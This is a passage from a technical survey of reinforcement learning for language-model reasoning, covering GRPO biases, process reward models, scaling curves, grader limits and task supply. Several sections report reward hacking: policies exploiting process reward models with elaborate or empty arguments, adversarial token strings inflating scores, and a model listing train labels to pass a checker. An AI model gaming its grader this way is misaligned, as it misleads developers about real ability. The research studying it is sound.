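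Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, when many researchers took the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their fix, Dr. GRPO, divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length allowed, and drops the division by the standard deviation. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening the responses after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, responses stopped growing, wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter, and accuracy didn't fall. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length term.

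Five open-source implementations of PPO had the same length bias, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. The DAPO method avoids this bias within a group by dividing by the total number of tokens in all the responses, which gives every token equal weight.

The practical effect is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it "not very significant" in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong responses roughly balance, but finds it stronger in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses. In a small test on 100 GSM8K questions, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before GRPO and 295 after an early phase of training, while right answers stayed at 212.

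The wrong answers in that test were already a third longer than the right ones before training, probably because harder questions take more working. A developer therefore can't diagnose the bias from a gap in length alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base were longer under GRPO's averaging, which fits the theory but could partly reflect the same difference in difficulty. Comparing two optimisers on the same questions, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better test.

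### Hard and easy tasks

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts. In a group of eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if only one is, so the division multiplies the second task's weight by 1.5 relative to the first. In a group of 64, it multiplies the weight of a task with one right response by four relative to a task with half right. Tasks where only one response is wrong get the same increase, so the division favors tasks the policy has almost mastered as much as the hard tasks a developer might want to emphasize.

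Another distortion remains even without that division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers only groups with both right and wrong responses, since the others produce no update. Suppose the policy solves a task 5% of the time. About two-thirds of its groups of eight contain no right response. In the rest, at least one response in eight is right, so the group's success rate is at least 12.5%. A right response therefore gets an advantage of at most 0.875 before any scaling, compared with 0.95 if it were measured against the true success rate.

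The bias reverses on easy tasks, where a wrong response gets too small a penalty. With groups of eight, the estimated advantage is always too low when the policy's success rate is below one in eight, and always too high when the rate is above seven in eight. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. A lone right response in a group of eight then gets +2.65, but it would get +4.36 with the true mean and standard deviation for a 5% success rate.

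The paper's title overstates its result. Yang and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased across all groups, including those that produce no update, so the errors cancel on average over all the responses the policy generates.

Their remedy keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate and treats tasks below it as hard. On hard tasks it strengthens the push towards right responses and weakens the push against wrong ones, and on easy tasks it does the opposite. This raised GRPO's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, the improvement on MATH-500 came from the hardest problems. With a fixed cut-off instead of the running estimate, the smaller model still averaged 47.8% to 48.1%, so most of the gain came from reweighting hard and easy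 tasks. The method is useful, but these results are weak evidence that bias caused GRPO's lower scores.

### Right answers from faulty steps

A checker that compares only final answers gives full reward to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same trick wrongly turns 16/63 into 1/3. Training discourages the trick only if the policy is also trained on tasks where the trick gives a wrong answer.

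How often this happens depends on how easily a bad method can reach the right answer. Suppose a policy can work out 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get 55% right, and 27% of its rewarded answers will be guesses. On AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing almost never succeeds, though a flawed argument can still produce the right answer. GPT-5-nano listed train labels on most of the hardest logic tasks, which shows how common a shortcut can become when it reliably passes the checker. There is less evidence for ordinary mathematics. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies but give no overall rate of faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

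The obvious remedy is to reward each step of a solution. A process reward model scores the steps, and the training system combines the scores, for example by taking the last one or the lowest. Such a model requires labels for individual steps, which are hard to get right. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements of reasoning steps, are wrong.

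Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested whether such models recognise valid reasoning. Rewording a solution rarely changed its score by more than 0.1, as a developer would want. But when they paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Qwen process reward model's scores mostly stayed high. The Skywork model's scores typically fell by about 0.8 on these mismatches, but it was worse at detecting false assumptions inserted into the reasoning.

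In a search for strings that raise the score of a flawed solution, a sequence of 100 tokens, mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The larger Skywork model's score rose from 0.29 to at most 0.35, and the Qwen model's score fell.

Resistance to these strings didn't protect a reward model in training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with only the step scores as the reward. The reward rose above 0.9, while accuracy stayed below 4%. The Skywork model encouraged elaborate but flawed arguments. The Qwen model, which takes the lowest step score, encouraged responses with so little content that there was hardly anything to mark wrong.

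About 43% of the gain in reward came from style and, according to Gupta and Joshi, disappeared when the responses were rephrased. The other 57% can't have been much better, given the accuracy. AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, so the experiment doesn't show that step rewards destroy an ability the policy already had. Another experiment in the survey does suggest this, because accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the whole reward.

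In that work, the hacking didn't occur when the process reward model was used only on groups in which every response had failed the answer check. This restriction makes sense because those groups would otherwise provide no training signal, and in all other groups a well-argued wrong answer can't outscore a right one.

### Skills without a checker

Developers train models most heavily on skills that are easy to check, mainly mathematics and code. How much this training helps with other skills varies.

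In experiments by Damani and colleagues, ordinary training on HotpotQA raised accuracy by 23.3 points on that dataset but by only 0.6 points on six others. Training on mathematics raised accuracy by 16.8 points in mathematics and by 4.7 points on five datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, science and reading. Some of the 4.7-point gain may come from learning to answer in the required format, since the starting model had not been trained as an assistant.

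Damani and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. Training for reasoning often made models worse at this test. The only clear loss of accuracy came when they had the policy imitate 500 worked examples before training it on mathematics with the confidence reward. Its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, four points below the starting model's. They suspect the imitation stage made it forget some of what it had learned earlier.

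Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 grade-school problems and raised its average score on harder mathematics benchmarks from 24.2% to about 40%. But the starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. With no prompt format, the untrained model averaged 33.1%, so more than half of the improvement restored ability that the format had suppressed.

They conclude that this kind of training strengthens reasoning habits the model already has and adds little knowledge. Their results with Llama 3.2 3B fit that view, since the model barely improved until they pretrained it further on mathematical text. It could also explain why transfer was uneven in Damani's experiments. Careful working may help with science questions as well as equations, but practice at combining paragraphs won't supply an obscure fact the model never learned.

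All of these tests use questions with short answers that a program can mark, so they can't measure whether a policy has become worse at writing a tactful letter or noticing what a user really needs. Standard benchmarks help little, since most also score responses as right or wrong. To find out, a developer would have to ask people to compare the policy's letters and conversations from before and after training.

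## How far more compute and more tasks carry

When a program can grade a skill, a developer can at least measure the improvement from more training. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Another tenfold increase makes sense only if the policy keeps improving, the grader stays reliable and there are still tasks to learn from.

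### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with an answer checker as the reward. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of its responses that were correct, on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the pass rate at the start and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

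With R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.45 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.50 after 10,000, 0.54 after 20,000 and 0.57 after 40,000. The first doubling of compute adds five points, the second four and the third fewer than three, as the pass rate approaches its upper limit of 0.60.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The run closely followed the prediction towards a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data. Based on three repeats of a shorter run, they treated differences in the ceiling of up to 0.02 as noise.

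### What raises the ceiling

The standard recipe in these experiments, ScaleRL, used 768 responses per step (16 to each of 48 problems) and about 14,000 tokens per response. The table shows how the fitted curve changed when Khatri and colleagues varied one setting:

| Setting | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| 512 responses per step | 2,818 | 0.605 |
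| 2,048 responses per step | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| 32 responses per problem, same total | 2,936 | 0.595 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

A larger model, longer responses and larger batches raised the performance ceiling. The larger model also beat the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

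Longer responses and larger batches slow early progress, so a short test can favour the wrong setting. If the curves for batches of 768 and 2,048 responses both start at 0.30, the larger batch is 13 points behind after 10,000 GPU-hours and overtakes the smaller one only at about 40,000.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and how to normalise advantages, mainly changed the speed of training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore made little difference here.

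The evidence is mixed for a third group of choices. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of a basic recipe from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Replacing the loss function and dropping uninformative tasks also helped. But when they removed these improvements from the finished recipe one at a time, every ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin. The improvements may partly overlap, each preventing instability that the others would also prevent. A developer with a stable recipe probably gains more from a larger model or batch than from another change to the loss.

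### A straight line, and how far ahead either law holds

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a simpler law:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Under this law, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the score, and C_ref is the compute at which the line starts to rise above the starting score. The law can't hold forever, because at five points per doubling, a policy scoring 45% would reach 100% after 11 more doublings.

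One copy of Qwen3-14B was trained on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Two laws, a straight line and an S-curve, were fitted to the first 200 steps. Training then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable, and nothing in the data showed which would better predict later progress. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other's progress slowed as the S-curve predicted.

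The fitted ceilings were unreliable at this scale. For the policy trained on both subjects, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. On MATH-500, the ceiling was 100% for the mathematics policy and 90.4% for the two-subject policy, even though the two-subject policy was slightly ahead at step 200.

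Khatri's ceilings are more trustworthy because those runs had visibly levelled off, but they apply to one model, one set of problems and similar test questions. Cheng and colleagues found predictions less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Some skills also got worse. For example, training on mathematics lowered Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 66.2% to 59.6%.

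### When the reward rises and quality falls

These curves plot a grader's scores, which can keep rising after the policy has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human labels, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored those policies.

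The true reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning:

true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

For best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one:

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α = 1 and β = 0.5 in reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, then falls to 0.98 at d = 5 and zero at d = 7.4, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

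Larger reward models had a smaller β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. Training on more comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

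The formula also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by retraining the reward model during a run. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the true reward is β × d × log k higher than with a single reward model. With two stages, the true reward at the old peak would rise from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which may be optimistic because a stronger policy makes subtler mistakes.

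In experiments by Helff, Huang and Mahmoud, other graders produced similar curves, but the timing varied too much for one formula. In a coding experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a policy graded by a 4-billion-parameter model reached a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for one graded by a 30-billion-parameter model. They also note that no theory yet covers errors a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO. Researchers therefore can't tell from a smooth reward curve whether there is a loophole the policy hasn't found yet.

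### The cap set by an imperfect grader

An imperfect grader also limits how much a developer can improve a policy's answers without more training. Rejection sampling draws responses until one scores above a threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *ROC-n-reroll* that with unlimited compute, rejection sampling and best-of-n reach the same accuracy, which is limited by the grader.

Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and at a lenient threshold the grader accepts 80% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones. Half of the accepted responses are then right, and it takes about three draws on average to get an accepted response. A stricter threshold requires more draws, and it raises accuracy among the accepted responses only if it removes a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones.

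Two graders can perform identically at a lenient threshold and still have very different limits on accuracy. At a threshold that accepts only 1% of right responses, one grader might accept 0.25% of wrong responses, which leaves accuracy at 50%, while the other might accept 0.01%, which raises it to 96%. The developer needs hundreds of draws per accepted response to tell them apart. The limit depends on the slope at the strictest end of the grader's ROC curve, which plots the two acceptance rates against each other. Tests that use little compute measure the lenient end, and Dorner and colleagues conclude that such tests generally can't predict accuracy at high compute. Their experiments with Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K and MATH-500 confirmed the theory.

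Forecasts can still succeed under extra assumptions about the grader. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), with a simulated grader, forecasts from 32 samples per problem had an average error of 1.9 percentage points over budgets of up to 8,192 samples, compared with 7.6 for a power law. With a language model grading software fixes, the method was more accurate than the power law when responses scoring above a threshold were accepted (an error of 2.7 points against 6.7), but less accurate when the highest-scoring response was picked (3.3 against 1.6). The tests on software fixes stopped at 16 samples.

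When wrong answers are harmful, more sampling can make results worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modeled coding tasks with faulty tests and found that the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even if the attempts used no compute. Problems still unsolved after a few attempts are often too hard for the policy, so a program that finally passes the tests is likely to be wrong.

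Dorner's cap doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the policy changes. If a developer trained the 20% policy on its accepted responses and it learned to match them, it would be right 50% of the time. If the grader's error rates stayed the same, a second round would take it to 80% and a third to 94%. But they are unlikely to stay the same, since the wrong responses that remain after each round are the ones the grader is most likely to accept. Improvement stops once the grader accepts the remaining wrong responses as often as right ones.

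### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Even a perfect grader can only select from what the policy produces. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the shortfall from the best possible result depends on the policy's coverage as well as on the grader's ROC curve. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends coverage or only makes the policy better at what it could already do.

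The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p, the chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99%. After training, it solves half of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half. Pass@1 has risen to 40%, which makes the model much more useful for a single attempt, but pass@100 has fallen to 50%.

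Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that their trained models solved more problems than the base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. They took this as evidence that training doesn't give a model new reasoning abilities.

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets, and reported solutions that the base model could not reach. Wen and colleagues replied instead that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach right answers through bad reasoning. Counting only the solutions with sound reasoning can change which model scores higher.

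Cheng and colleagues tested both of their trained Qwen policies with 1,024 attempts per problem:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% |
| | 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% |
| | 1,024 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 1 | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% |
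| | 1,024 | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| BoxNet | 1 | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| | 1,024 | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Training improved the success rate of single attempts in every case, but it raised coverage in some cases and lowered it in others. The largest gains came on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes, where the base model rarely succeeded.

The AIME differences are too small to support either side. Each contest has 30 problems, and the mathematics policy lost two on AIME 2024 and gained two on AIME 2025. On three of those four problems, the model that succeeded did so in only one to three of 1,024 attempts, so repeating the test could easily reverse the result. On GPQA-Diamond, the base model reached 100%, but random guessing among four options would reach 99% within 16 attempts.

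Individual problems give clearer evidence, with some changes too large for chance to explain. On one CodeContests problem, which involves summing differences over up to 100,000 numbers, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The policy trained on mathematics and code never solved it, because all its programs were too slow. On another problem, the base model failed every time and the trained policy succeeded 74 times. After mathematics training, Google's Gemma 3 12B went from no successes to 749 on one BoxNet puzzle.

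Cheng and colleagues think training changes how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies. They had a language model classify the methods in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method missing from the base model's 16. The base model may still use those methods occasionally, since a method it uses in 5% of responses has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

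Training can narrow what a model can do, as Yue and colleagues argued, but it doesn't always. No finite sample can prove that an ability is entirely new, because the base model might have had it at a very low rate. With no successes in 1,024 attempts, that rate could still be as high as 0.29%. For a user, a rise from at most 0.29% to Gemma's 73% is as good as a new ability. It is less clear whether training could produce a solution that the base model would never write, and runs of 200 steps can't rule it out.

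### Running out of tasks

As a policy improves, fewer of its tasks remain useful for training, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all pass or all fail. With 16 responses per task, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time produces such a group 19% of the time. At a 99% success rate, this rises to 85%.

Khatri and colleagues dropped groups whose attempts all earned the same reward from each update, and permanently removed any task that the policy had solved at least 90% of the time. Each measure raised the fitted ceiling when tested as the only change. Permanent removal loses some training signal, since four in five groups at a 90% pass rate still contain a failure, but the policy learns little from those groups for the compute they use.

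Reusing tasks worked for a surprisingly long time. The 100,000-hour run lasted 7,400 steps, and its pass rate was still following the predicted curve at the end. If its batch size of 2,048 counts responses, as the other batch sizes do, the run drew nearly 950,000 tasks from a pool of about 52,000, so it drew each task an average of 18 times.

As a policy improves, the tasks it still fails are increasingly likely to be faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have a wrong reference answer or a broken test. Once the policy solves 80% of the sound tasks, 21% of the unsolved ones are faulty, and at 98% the share rises to 72%. This helps explain why OpenAI found faults in most of the SWE-bench tasks that its models repeatedly failed. A developer who responds to slow progress by concentrating on unsolved tasks should check them for faults first.

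Automatic generation can supply more tasks. The easiest method starts from the answer, for example by adding a bug to working code or by computing a sum and then asking for it. Many generators can also make tasks harder as the policy improves, with longer sums or more boxes to move. But a policy that trains on a million sums still practises only addition, so it can learn less from generated tasks than their number suggests.

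The variety of tasks may matter more than their number. In Cheng's experiment, adding 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems raised the policy's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 33.5% to 44.4%, although AIME contains no coding. This result comes from one run with the coding problems and one without. But Khatri and colleagues also trained on mathematics and code together and saw no gain in their mathematics ceiling, which was 0.595, compared with 0.610 from mathematics alone.

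Little public evidence shows what generated environments achieved in 2026. Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September and found audits of graders for agent tasks, but no studies that trained a policy to measure how those graders' errors affect it. Pipelines can produce tens of thousands of coding tasks, as DeepSeek's did for V3.2. Training one policy on generated tasks and another on hand-built tasks, with the same compute, and comparing them on a separate test would show how well generated tasks can replace hand-built ones.

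### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) summarises his case and disputes part of it. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer responses. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer responses every time someone uses the model. Ord also estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

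Ord's estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's readings of the scores put that factor closer to 4,000, because a gain of 33 points is slightly more than half a gain of 60. Ord found other comparisons, such as o1 with o3, broadly consistent with his estimate.

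Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the better use of compute for tasks a model can already solve. It objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods change the slope. It cites ScaleRL, whose curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable benchmarks, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100.

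Epoch AI also expects the burden on users to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them.

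Work on 2026 models supports parts of both positions. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark, in which training scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps. That fits Ord's view that each further gain takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, though the gains hadn't stopped. The longer responses that raised Khatri's ceiling also support Ord's point about length. But the saving per task that Anthropic claims for Opus 5.5 fits the falling costs that Epoch AI describes. None of these results compares training compute with inference compute at the scale of a frontier model, so they can't confirm or refute the factor of 10,000.

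In a rough comparison using Cheng's smaller models, the base model solved 32.3% of AIME 2024 problems within four attempts, about as many as the mathematics policy solved in one. Training therefore saved about three of every four attempts and removed the need for a perfect grader to pick out the right one. For a model that answers millions of questions, that saving can cover a large training bill even if the next improvement costs ten times as much. Ord's objection is stronger for a hard task that someone needs done only once, soon after the first capable model appears and before the price has fallen.
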